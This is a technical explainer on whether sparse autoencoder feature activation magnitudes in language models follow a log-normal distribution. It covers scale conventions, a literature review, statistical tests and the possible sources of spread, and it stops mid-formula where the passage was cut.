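# Log-normal feature activation magnitudes in sparse autoencoders and their consequences for training

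## What is a feature activation, and what would make its size log-normal?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activity vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable property of the text, called a feature.

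The weights in that sum are the feature activations. Each is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest. One claim is that the positive values range over orders of magnitude and are roughly log-normal, meaning that a histogram of their logarithms looks like a bell curve. The shape of that histogram affects nearly every step of training, because reconstruction errors, sparsity penalties, firing thresholds and optimisers all depend on the size of activations. But size has to be measured in some unit, and the claim could refer to at least four different histograms.

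### From activity vector to latents and back

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activity vector with $n$ entries. The SAE approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in the same space as $\mathbf{x}$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0$ is the amount of that direction present. The $M$ units that carry the numbers $f_i$ are the latents, and $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues worked with a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, though they studied one with 4,096 most closely. The excess of directions over dimensions reflects the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.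 Recovering so many weights from so short a vector is possible only if nearly all of them are zero.

Older methods of this kind solve a fresh search problem for every vector, which, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, does not scale to modern language models. An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through an encoder:

$$\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = g(\mathbf{z}).$$

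The entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are pre-activations and may have either sign; the activation function $g$ turns most of them into zeros. The decoder is the weighted sum above, with the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ as the columns of its weight matrix. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

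The squared distance is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. L0, the number of active latents, measures sparsity directly, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Bricken and colleagues therefore used the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, which increases with their size as well as their number.

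ReLU and TopK are two of the four activation functions that recur in the literature. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative pre-activations with zero and passes positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled TopK autoencoders up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

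Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the limit of $k$ active latents per token with a limit for the whole batch. In a batch of $B$ tokens, they keep the $B \times k$ largest activations, whichever tokens they belong to. In their experiments, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. Outside training, they use one global threshold so that a token's result doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept.

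JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i > 0$. A pre-activation above $\theta_i$ passes through unchanged and anything below becomes zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, designed their SAEs around it so that the question of whether a latent is active could come apart from the question of how strongly. (How one trains a threshold through a jump is a problem of its own.)

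### Why a magnitude needs a scale

Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 and an activation of 3 on some token. Double the vector and halve the activation. The latent still adds the same vector to the reconstruction, because for any positive constant $c$

$$f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \frac{f_i}{c}\,(c\,\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Dividing a latent's encoder row and bias by $c > 0$ and multiplying its decoder vector by $c$ leaves the output of a ReLU autoencoder unchanged. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the threshold must also be divided by $c$. TopK and BatchTopK rank latents against one another, so rescaling one latent can change which are kept, and the output stays the same only if the same latents are kept. Within that limit, the scale of $f_i$ is arbitrary, so an activation of 3 in one latent and 0.3 in another may describe contributions of equal length.

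An ordinary L1 penalty makes the ambiguity harmful, because it halves along with the activation in the example above. Training can thus lower the penalty as far as it likes by inflating the decoder, with no gain in sparsity. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder column to length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) took another way out: it let the columns have any length and charged for $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ in place of $f_i$, a change its authors thought the most important one they had made to their training since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The quantity

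$$a_i = f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

does not move under the exchange, and it has a plain meaning as the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. It is the activation in the sense that matters for comparing sizes, and its value on tokens where the latent fires is the magnitude.

One can permanently convert a trained SAE to this convention by multiplying each encoder row and bias by the norm of the matching decoder column, then dividing the column by that norm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) kept the convention after the team moved to JumpReLU, and stored each threshold as its logarithm. Converting a JumpReLU SAE also requires multiplying each threshold by the matching norm, or the features would fire on different tokens.

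Taking logarithms gives $\ln a_i = \ln f_i + \ln\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$. For a single latent, the decoder norm shifts the histogram of log activations without changing its shape or width. But pooling raw $f_i$ values across many latents mixes the spread of the decoder norms with the spread of the activations if the autoencoder leaves those norms unconstrained.

Input scaling also affects the histogram. Anthropic multiplies a whole dataset by one constant so that the average vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, which again only shifts the histogram. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries and then divide each vector by its own length, which can change the histogram's shape. They report that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the vectors at the first position of a text are more than ten times as long as the others. If every vector is multiplied by the same constant, this difference in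 length alone may separate a latent's activations at the first position from its activations elsewhere by about 2.3 (the logarithm of 10) on the natural-log axis. Dividing each vector by its own length removes this source of spread.

### The log-normal distribution

A positive quantity $X$ is log-normal if $\ln X$ has a normal distribution. Two parameters describe it: $\mu$, the mean of the logarithm, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm, or log-spread. The density is

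$$p(x) = \frac{1}{x\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x>0.$$

Half the values lie below $\exp(\mu)$, the median. The moments all follow from one formula, $\mathbb{E}[X^m] = \exp(m\mu + m^2\sigma^2/2)$, which gives a mean of $\exp(\mu+\sigma^2/2)$ and a second moment, the average of the squares, of $\exp(2\mu+2\sigma^2)$. Multiplying $X$ by a constant changes $\mu$ and leaves $\sigma$ as it was, so $\sigma$ is the parameter that survives a change of unit. With $\mu = 0$:

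| | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ | $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ |
| Second moment | $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ | $e^{8} \approx 2{,}981$ |
| Range of the middle 95% of values | 0.14 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 50 |
| Share of the sum of squares from the largest 1% of values | 37% | 95% |

The typical value is the same in both columns, but the second moment differs by a factor of about 400. The last row follows from the fact that weighting a log-normal by $x^2$ gives another log-normal with the same $\sigma$ and with $\mu$ raised by $2\sigma^2$. The largest 1% of values therefore contribute a share $\Phi(2\sigma - 2.33)$ of the second moment, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\sigma = 2$ this share is about 95%, so any average of squares mostly reflects the top 1%.

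The range in the table also shows how large $\sigma$ must be for values to span orders of magnitude. The middle 95% of values covers about $1.7\sigma$ powers of ten, which is a factor of 50 when $\sigma = 1$ and about 2,500 when $\sigma = 2$. Many papers plot base-10 logarithms, which have standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.87 for these two distributions.

A log-normal is easy to mistake for a power law, whose density falls as a fixed power of $x$ and plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The log-normal plots as a parabola on those axes, but it is nearly straight if $\sigma$ is large. At $\sigma = 2$, its slope changes by only about 0.6 over a tenfold range of $x$, which is hard to see in a noisy tail. In *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, Mitzenmacher describes coming to the subject through a dispute over which of the two distributions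 fits computer file sizes, and finds that the processes that generate the two are naturally connected.

### Products and sums

The usual reason to expect a log-normal is multiplication. If $X = F_1 F_2 \cdots F_m$ with every factor positive, then

$$\ln X = \ln F_1 + \ln F_2 + \cdots + \ln F_m ,$$

and the central limit theorem applies to the right-hand side. When the factors are independent, their logarithms have finite variance and no single one of them dominates, the sum approaches a normal distribution as $m$ grows, so $X$ approaches a log-normal. It does not take many factors to get a wide one. Let each factor be 2 or ½ on the toss of a coin. Each logarithm is then $\pm 0.69$, and ten tosses give a log-spread of $0.69 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 2.2$, wider than the right-hand column of the table.

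The SAE equations contain no such product. A pre-activation is a sum of one term for each entry of the activity vector, plus a bias, and sums of many independent terms of similar size tend toward a normal distribution. A natural first guess is therefore that an activation is a normal variable with negative values set to zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, draws each active feature's coefficient from this distribution, a rectified Gaussian, by default. The terms in a real pre-activation are far from independent, so this argument doesn't prove that activations have a normal shape. But it does mean that a log-normal distribution, if one appears, has to come from the text or the language model, and explaining it requires finding where the multiplication happens.

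A normal distribution cut off at zero can also span nearly two orders of magnitude, so a span that wide does not by itself favour the log-normal. The middle 95% of the positive values of a standard normal variable runs from 0.031 to 2.24, a factor of about 70, compared with a factor of 50 for a log-normal with $\sigma = 1$. In the cut-off normal, the median is about 21 times the lower end of this range, and the upper end is only 3.3 times the median. In the log-normal, both ratios are 7.1. A long tail of large values on a logarithmic axis is therefore better evidence for the log-normal than a long tail of tiny ones, which any density that stays above zero as $x$ approaches zero will produce.

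### Four distributions that look alike

A sparse autoencoder's activations can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per latent. Nearly all the cells are zero. In one of the configurations that Bussmann and colleagues trained, 32 of 12,288 latents are active on a token, so 99.7% of the cells are zero. The distribution of a latent's activations therefore combines a spike at zero, which holds a share $1-p_i$ of the tokens, where $p_i$ is the firing frequency, with a density $q_i(a)$ over positive magnitudes, which holds the rest. Only the positive part can be log-normal, because zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every cell before taking logarithms would just turn the spike into an artificial hump at the left of the histogram.

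The activation function also affects the distribution of positive magnitudes. A JumpReLU latent cannot have a positive magnitude below its threshold, so its positive magnitudes are at best log-normal truncated from below. If the threshold fell at the median of an underlying log-normal, truncation would reduce the standard deviation of the log magnitudes from $\sigma$ to about $0.6\sigma$.

The distribution can be over **one latent's magnitudes across tokens**. Each data point is then a token on which that latent fired, and $\sigma$ describes how much its activation strength varies between those tokens. This is the most literal reading of "activation sizes are log-normal", and each latent can have its own distribution shape. Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that these distributions often have several peaks.

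The non-zero activations of all latents can also be pooled into one histogram. Frequent latents dominate it, since a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens contributes 10,000 times as many points as one that fires on a token in 100,000. The variance of the pooled log magnitudes is the average variance within latents plus the variance between the latents' mean log magnitudes, both weighted by firing frequency. A pooled standard deviation of 1.4 could therefore come from a standard deviation of 1 within latents and 1 between them, or from latents that each fire at a nearly constant strength but differ from one another. In the second case, the pooled distribution can look log-normal even though no single latent's distribution does. Conversely, if every latent is log-normal but their typical strengths fall into two groups, the pooled histogram can have two peaks on a log axis.

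Activation size can mean the average for each latent, compared across latents. Each latent contributes one number, so a rare latent counts as much as a frequent one. The resulting distribution depends on which average is used. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which covers TopK autoencoders trained on scientific papers, lists the mean over non-zero activations separately from firing density. Gao and colleagues instead plot the expected squared activation, which they call importance, because it approximates how much reconstruction error the latent removes. Deleting a contribution of length $a_i$ from a reconstruction raises the squared error by exactly $a_i^2$ if the remaining error is at right angles to the latent's direction. The expectation includes tokens where the latent is silent, so importance equals the firing frequency $p_i$ times the mean square of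 the non-zero activations. A wide spread in importance may therefore be mostly a spread in firing frequency.

Rare latents also add noise. Gao and colleagues took their counts over 15 million tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens appears about 15 times. If its magnitudes were log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, the standard error of their mean square would be nearly twice the mean square.

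**Firing frequency across latents.** Each latent again contributes one number, here the share of tokens $p_i$ on which it is active, regardless of how strongly it activates. Gao and colleagues found the logarithm of this frequency, which they call latent density, to be approximately Gaussian. This result is easy to misremember as one about activation strength, since both are histograms of a logarithm taken from the same autoencoder. But the distribution of frequencies implies little about the distribution of magnitudes, as *SynthSAEBench* shows. It makes firing probabilities fall off by default as a power of a feature's rank, as word frequencies do, and sets the mean and spread of each feature's magnitude through separate parameters. A user can thus generate features whose frequencies differ a thousandfold but whose magnitudes, whenever they fire, are all close to 1.

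## What have measurements of activation sizes shown?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to fit a log-normal distribution to the positive activations of an SAE's latents and compare the fit with alternatives. Histograms of activation strength with a logarithmic horizontal axis are also hard to find. Most log-scale histograms in the SAE literature show how often latents fire. A few papers report each latent's total contribution, and a few describe individual latents, some of which clearly do not follow a single log-normal distribution.

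### How often latents fire

The best-documented bell curve on a log axis is Gao and colleagues' distribution of firing frequencies across latents. Its peak moved to lower frequencies as they added latents and kept $k$ the same. Some shift is unavoidable, because the average firing frequency in a TopK autoencoder with $M$ latents is $k/M$. That constraint fixes only the average, so it doesn't explain the bell shape.

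Other autoencoders have differently shaped frequency distributions. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, which reimplemented the L1 autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues, found two distinct groups of latents, with about 60% in a group that fired extremely rarely. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) shows a smooth, long-tailed histogram for a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents and reports no dead ones. Gao and colleagues took special measures to keep latents from dying, so whether a separate group of very rarely firing latents appears may depend more on the autoencoder's training than on the language model.

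Researchers have identified a few of the latents at the upper end of the distribution. In all the GPT-2 small autoencoders that Gao and colleagues inspected, the two densest latents were the same. One activated more strongly as the text went on and fired on about 40% of tokens, while the other activated less strongly as the text went on and fired on about 35%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies a separate group of latents, those that fire on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

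*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a latent as present only where its activation exceeds the median of all positive activations in the same autoencoder, and plots the resulting rates on a base-10 log axis. If two latents fire equally often, the one with stronger activations will exceed this threshold more often. The plotted rates therefore depend on both frequency and strength, and one can't recover the distribution of either from them.

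### How much each latent contributes

Gao and colleagues also plotted a histogram of importance, the expected squared activation, with one entry per latent. They thought its logarithm looked somewhat closer to a Laplace distribution than to a normal one. A Laplace distribution has a sharp central peak and tails that fall exponentially. If the logarithm of importance $I$ follows a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, then $I$ itself has a power-law tail above its median:

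$$P(I > y) \propto y^{-1/b}.$$

Far enough out, a tail like this contains more extreme values than any log-normal, so a few latents would account for even more of the reconstruction than they would under a log-normal.

The result also bears on activation strength, because a latent's log importance is the log of its firing frequency plus the log of its mean squared activation when it fires. If these two terms were jointly normal across latents, their sum would be normal too. So if firing frequencies are log-normal and importance isn't, either the mean squared activations aren't log-normal across latents, or they depend on frequency in a way that a joint normal distribution can't describe. This evidence is weak, because Gao and colleagues report only an impression of the plot, without a fit, and importance estimates for rare latents are noisy.

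*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compares latents' mean squared activations and firing frequencies under standard training and under a hierarchical loss. The hierarchical loss scores the reconstruction from the largest activation alone, then from the largest two, and so on up to 128. It produced more latents with a high mean squared activation than standard training did and shifted firing frequencies down, so at least part of the distribution's shape comes from the training loss.

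*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) supplies numbers that one can check against a log-normal. In the median SAE, 3.3% of features held half of the total activation magnitude, 11.8% held three quarters, and 26.6% held nine tenths. If the totals are log-normal across latents with log-spread $\sigma$, the top fraction $q$ of latents holds a share

$$\Phi(\sigma - z_q)$$

of the whole, where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. Solving for $\sigma$ gives 1.84, 1.86 and 1.91, which is close to a single value.

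Other distributions fit the same three numbers less well. A log-normal that matches the first number predicts that 11.8% of latents hold 74% of the total and that 26.6% hold 89%. For the same shares of latents, a power law that matches the first number predicts 65% and 76%. The Weibull distribution, a family that includes the exponential but can have a much heavier tail, predicts 79% and 94%.

This is the closest thing to a published test of log-normality for SAEs, but it doesn't isolate activation strength. A latent's total magnitude is the number of tokens it fires on times its average activation on those tokens. Log-normal firing frequencies would therefore produce the same pattern even if every latent always fired with a strength of 1.

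### Single latents across tokens

The third-densest latent in the GPT-2 small autoencoders of Gao and colleagues fires on about 30% of tokens. Its activation is large on the first token of a text, where the most common value is between 14.6 and 14.8, and much smaller on later tokens. The texts were 64 tokens long, so if the latent fires on every first token, those tokens make up only about 5% of its activations. Gao and colleagues could find no meaning in the smaller values, and conjecture that they are interference with the direction that marks the first position.

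A histogram of this latent's log activations would thus have a narrow spike at the right and a separate mass of smaller values to its left, a shape that no single log-normal can match. The range of 14.6 to 14.8 is hard to compare with anything outside that latent because Gao and colleagues don't explain the scale. They describe their inputs as having length 1, but an activation of 14.7 on a decoder vector of length 1 would add a vector far longer than the input.

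Their remark that many latents have several modes is anecdotal, but others have noticed the same thing. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, includes five latents with two-peaked activation distributions because earlier work had described such latents as particularly high in quality. All 205 latents in the benchmark were chosen by hand, so the proportion with two peaks doesn't indicate how common they are in general.

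Most SAEs set small activations to zero, which hides the lower end of each latent's distribution. The bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained on Qwen3-0.6B have no sparsifying activation function. Each latent is the product of two projections of the input,

$$f_j(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{l}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})(\mathbf{r}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

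and it can take any value, including negative ones. Dooms and Gauderis sampled 128,000 activations of one latent, which responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". In magnitude, 99% of them were below $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$. They describe the histogram as representative of other latents, some of which have a denser or longer tail.

So a latent can respond very selectively without any threshold. The histogram doesn't show whether its activations are log-normal, because only the count axis is logarithmic. The activation axis is linear, so the small values crowd together near zero and their distribution isn't visible. The value $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$ is also hard to interpret without the lengths of $\mathbf{l}_j$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$. The training set-up is unclear too, since the text describes an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty but the caption gives the penalty a weight of 1.

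The product in the formula would create a peak near zero even in unstructured data. If the two projections were independent normal variables with mean zero, the density of their product would grow without limit as the product approached zero. The product's absolute value would span about 3.2 orders of magnitude between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Multiplying just two factors can therefore produce a very wide range, but the resulting distribution is far from log-normal.

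*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares the activations of different latents on the same token. Averaged over 2,000 activity vectors with about 21 active latents each, the strongest latent supplied about 49% of the total activation norm and the second about 10%, after which the contributions levelled off. For the largest of 21 independent log-normal values to typically supply half the total, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2, and the second-largest would then typically supply nearly a fifth, compared with the 10% measured. One dominant latent and a group of weaker latents of similar strength seems a better description of these averages.

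### What simulated data assume

Researchers who train SAEs on artificial data must choose a magnitude distribution, and their choices differ. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) build activity vectors from 3,200 known features and draw the magnitude of each active feature from a distribution they write as Log-Normal(0, 0.25). In one setting they also vary the firing probabilities from about three in a million to 6%, citing the long-tailed activations of real SAEs as the reason, but they give no such evidence for the magnitudes.

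*Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes the same choice and states that 0.25 is $\sigma$. The 99th percentile of magnitudes is then only 3.2 times the 1st percentile. If Korznikov and colleagues mean 0.25 as the variance, the ratio in their simulation is about 10. Both distributions are much narrower than the claim that activations span orders of magnitude would imply. Differences in magnitude therefore can't be the main reason that, for example, Korznikov and colleagues find that SAEs recover mainly the most frequent features.

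*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) generates activation magnitudes by adding an exponential variable to a fixed minimum. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) draws non-zero coefficients from a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and explores a heavy-tailed alternative in an appendix. *SynthSAEBench* uses rectified Gaussian features, which can produce a wide range of magnitudes when pooled, even though no individual feature is log-normal.

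### How to test for a log-normal

A wide range of activations is weak evidence that they are log-normal, because a half-normal distribution (a normal distribution cut off at zero) also produces a wide range. The table compares the half-normal and the exponential, neither of which involves multiplication, with a log-normal. Distances are in powers of ten.

| | 1st to 99th percentile | 1st percentile to median | Median to 99th percentile | Log-spread | Skewness of the logarithm |
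|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | −1.14 |
| Half-normal | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.11 | −1.53 |
| Log-normal, $\sigma = 1$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The log-normal has the narrowest range of the three distributions. A measured log-spread of 1.1 or 1.3 therefore does not support a log-normal, and strongly negative skewness in the logarithms is evidence against one.

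The half-normal is a useful baseline because an untrained encoder produces it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives this from the projection of a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ onto a random direction in $d$ dimensions, which is approximately normal with mean zero and variance $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2/d$. If the biases are zero, the positive activations of a randomly initialised ReLU encoder on one token are therefore approximately half-normal across latents.

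The lower tail is where the three distributions differ most. Let $u = \ln a$. The density of $u$ is

$$g(u) = a\,p(a),$$

where $p$ is the density of the activation $a$. If $p$ is roughly constant near zero, as it is for the exponential and the half-normal, then $g$ falls in proportion to $a$. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of 1. For a log-normal the slope is

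$$\frac{d \ln g}{du} = \frac{\mu - u}{\sigma^2},$$

which keeps increasing towards the left. At one hundredth of the median, the exponential's log-scale density is about 1/50 of its value at the median. For a log-normal with $\sigma = 1$ it is about 1/40,000.

This test needs enough values below $\exp(\mu - \sigma^2)$, the only region where the log-normal's slope exceeds 1. About 16% of the values lie there if $\sigma = 1$, but only 2.3% if $\sigma = 2$. When $\sigma = 2$, the upper tail is easier to use, because the log-normal's 99th percentile is about 105 times its median, compared with 6.6 times for an exponential.

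For ReLU autoencoders, the log-normal probably fails in the lower tail. Unless pre-activations are scarce just above zero, the density of activations is roughly flat there and the slope approaches 1. A ReLU latent might still be close to log-normal at larger activations.

JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK remove much of the lower tail, so an ordinary fit to the surviving values underestimates $\sigma$. The remedy is a truncated likelihood, which divides the density by the probability of exceeding the cut-off. For $N$ activations $a_t$ of a JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta$, in the same unit as the activations, the log-likelihood is

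$$\ln L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(a_t) - N \ln S(\theta), \qquad S(\theta) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\theta - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

$S$ is the survival function, the probability that a value exceeds $\theta$. *Bayesian significance test for discriminating between survival distributions* (2017) gives this function for the log-normal and for the gamma distribution, another family that contains the exponential. One can therefore apply the same correction to the alternatives to the log-normal.

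TopK's threshold varies by token. A latent survives on token $t$ only if its pre-activation exceeds $c_t$, the largest pre-activation that TopK discards there. The correction then becomes $\sum_t \ln S(c_t)$, and computing it requires saving pre-activations as well as activations. Losing small activations can matter even for frequent latents. Gao and colleagues thought that TopK was probably suppressing the lower values of the two position-tracking latents in GPT-2 small.

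The correction can't restore information that the threshold has removed. If the threshold lies far into the upper tail, a low $\mu$ with a large $\sigma$ may fit almost as well as a higher $\mu$ with a smaller $\sigma$. The starting point doesn't help identify an exponential either, since cutting one off at $\theta$ gives another exponential that begins at $\theta$.

Rather than test the log-normal alone, one can fit a family that contains its rivals. The generalised gamma distribution has a density proportional to

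$$x^{ac-1}\exp\!\left(-(x/s)^c\right),$$

where $s$ sets the scale. It is exponential at $a = c = 1$ and half-normal at $a = 0.5$, $c = 2$, and it approaches a log-normal as $a$ grows and $c$ shrinks with $c\sqrt{a}$ held at $1/\sigma$. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) applied it to the sizes of weights in 128 newly initialised matrices, where theory predicts a half-normal. The median estimates were $a = 0.502$ and $c = 1.997$, so the method found the right member of the family.

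In the same paper, the Weibull and gamma fits to the main body of the data differed by a median of only about 0.0002 in log-likelihood per observation, so the paper had to use their predictions of the tail to tell them apart. At that rate, 10,000 independent observations would produce a total difference of 2. Collecting that many from a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would take a billion tokens. Activations from the same document aren't independent, so the real requirement would be higher, and error bars should come from resampling whole documents.

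Goodness-of-fit tests separately check whether the best-fitting log-normal is close enough to the data. The Anderson–Darling test compares the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, giving extra weight to the tails. *Dynamics of Viscous Entrapped Saturated Zones in Partially Wetted Porous Media* (2018) applied it to fluid mechanics data with a fitted $\sigma$ of 1.59. The statistic, which is smaller for a better fit, was 0.58 for the log-normal, 11.8 for the Weibull and 32.3 for the gamma. Standard p-values for this test are too high when the parameters are estimated from the same data, but simulating new samples from the fitted distribution corrects for this. With millions of activations, the test will reject the log-normal for even a trivial deviation, so the size of the deviation matters more than the p-value.

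For SAEs, one would run these fits separately for each latent and compare them on held-out documents. Latents whose activations have two peaks need a mixture of distributions, but a mixture with enough components will fit almost anything. A useful control would be an SAE with a frozen random encoder, which Korznikov and colleagues trained by letting only the activation threshold and the decoder learn. If its activations fitted a log-normal as well as those of a fully trained SAE, the shape would come from the language model's activity vectors and not from the features that training had found.

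## Where does the wide spread of activations come from?

Without the bias, a latent's pre-activation is just the dot product of its encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ with the activity vector, so a positive activation on token $t$ is a product:

$$a_{it} = s_i\,\|\mathbf{x}_t\|\cos\theta_{it}, \qquad s_i = \|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

Here $\theta_{it}$ is the angle between the encoder row and the activity vector. In logarithms,

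$$\ln a_{it} = \ln s_i + \ln\|\mathbf{x}_t\| + \ln\cos\theta_{it}.$$

The encoder's dot product is therefore a product of three factors. That is too few for the central limit theorem to guarantee a log-normal, but each factor can widen the histogram. The scale $s_i$ depends only on the latent, the length $\|\mathbf{x}_t\|$ only on the token, and the cosine on both. The cosine reflects how strongly the latent's concept is present, as well as interference, the part of the dot product that comes from other features in the same vector.

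| Possible source | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Latents differ in typical size | The pooled histogram is wide, but each latent's own histogram is narrow |
| A concept is present to different degrees | Each latent's histogram is wide, and its strongest activations fall on the clearest examples |
| Activity vectors differ in length | All the active latents on a token with a long vector are large together |
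| Interference from other features | Many small activations fall on unrelated text |
| Selection by a threshold or TopK | The smallest values are missing, and those left are less spread out |

Concept strength can explain only a limited spread, because a cosine can't exceed 1. If all inputs have the same length and there is no bias, a latent's largest possible activation is its median activation divided by its median cosine. In a log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, the 97.5th percentile is 7.1 times the median, which requires a median cosine below about 0.14. A latent with a higher median cosine needs something else to produce such a long upper tail, such as longer input vectors or a negative bias.

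### Spread between latents and within them

Let $m_i$ and $v_i$ be the mean and variance of latent $i$'s log activations, and let $\pi_i = p_i/\sum_j p_j$ be its share of all the positive activations. The variance of the pooled log activations is then

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i \pi_i v_i}_{\text{within latents}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \pi_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}_{\text{between latents}}, \qquad \bar m = \sum_i \pi_i m_i .$$

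Suppose the log-spread is 0.8 between latents and 0.6 within them. The variances are 0.64 and 0.36, which add to 1.00, so the pooled log-spread is 1.0. Even if every latent always fired at its own typical strength, the pooled log-spread would still be 0.8.

With the same numbers, pooling can produce an apparent log-normal even when no single latent is close to log-normal. Suppose each latent fires at just two strengths, equally often, with the higher 3.3 times the lower. Its log activations are then two spikes 1.2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the latents' typical sizes are log-normal with a log-spread of 0.8 and don't depend on firing frequency, the pooled histogram of log activations is an equal mixture of two normal curves whose centres are only 1.5 standard deviations apart. This mixture has a single peak and is slightly flatter than a normal curve, with an excess kurtosis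 of −0.26 (a normal curve has 0), but few readers would notice the difference on a plot.

Thresholds can also create differences between latents. Suppose the activations of two JumpReLU latents would follow the same log-normal with $\sigma = 1$ without thresholds. If one latent's threshold is at the median and the other's is two standard deviations above it on the log axis, the mean log activation above the threshold is 0.80 higher than the original mean for the first latent and 2.37 higher for the second. Their typical activations therefore differ by a factor of about 4.8. A pooled histogram can't show whether such a difference comes from the thresholds or from the language model representing two concepts at different strengths.

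The simplest explanation for spread within a latent is that its concept comes in degrees. For example, Gao and colleagues found GPT-2 small latents whose activations grow or shrink with position in the text, and position can be measured without the autoencoder. Most concepts can't be measured so directly. Testing whether a latent for anger fires more strongly on angrier text would require independent ratings of the text, preferably including passages where the latent fires weakly.

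### The length of the activity vector

The tenfold difference in vector length that Gao and colleagues reported between first positions and the rest holds in GPT-2 small, except at early layers and the final one. The ratios are larger in newer models. Chanind-goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* reports that, in samples of two million tokens, vectors at the start of a sequence were 13.72 times as long as ordinary ones at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and 54.84 times as long at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. The post's appendix, however, gives 51.6 as the top of the range across the token classes it tested. Another class of tokens had vectors only 0.776 times the ordinary length.

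These ratios look large enough to explain a spread of orders of magnitude, but start tokens are rare. If a share $q$ of a latent's activations falls on vectors $K$ times as long as the rest, the difference in length adds

$$q(1-q)(\ln K)^2$$

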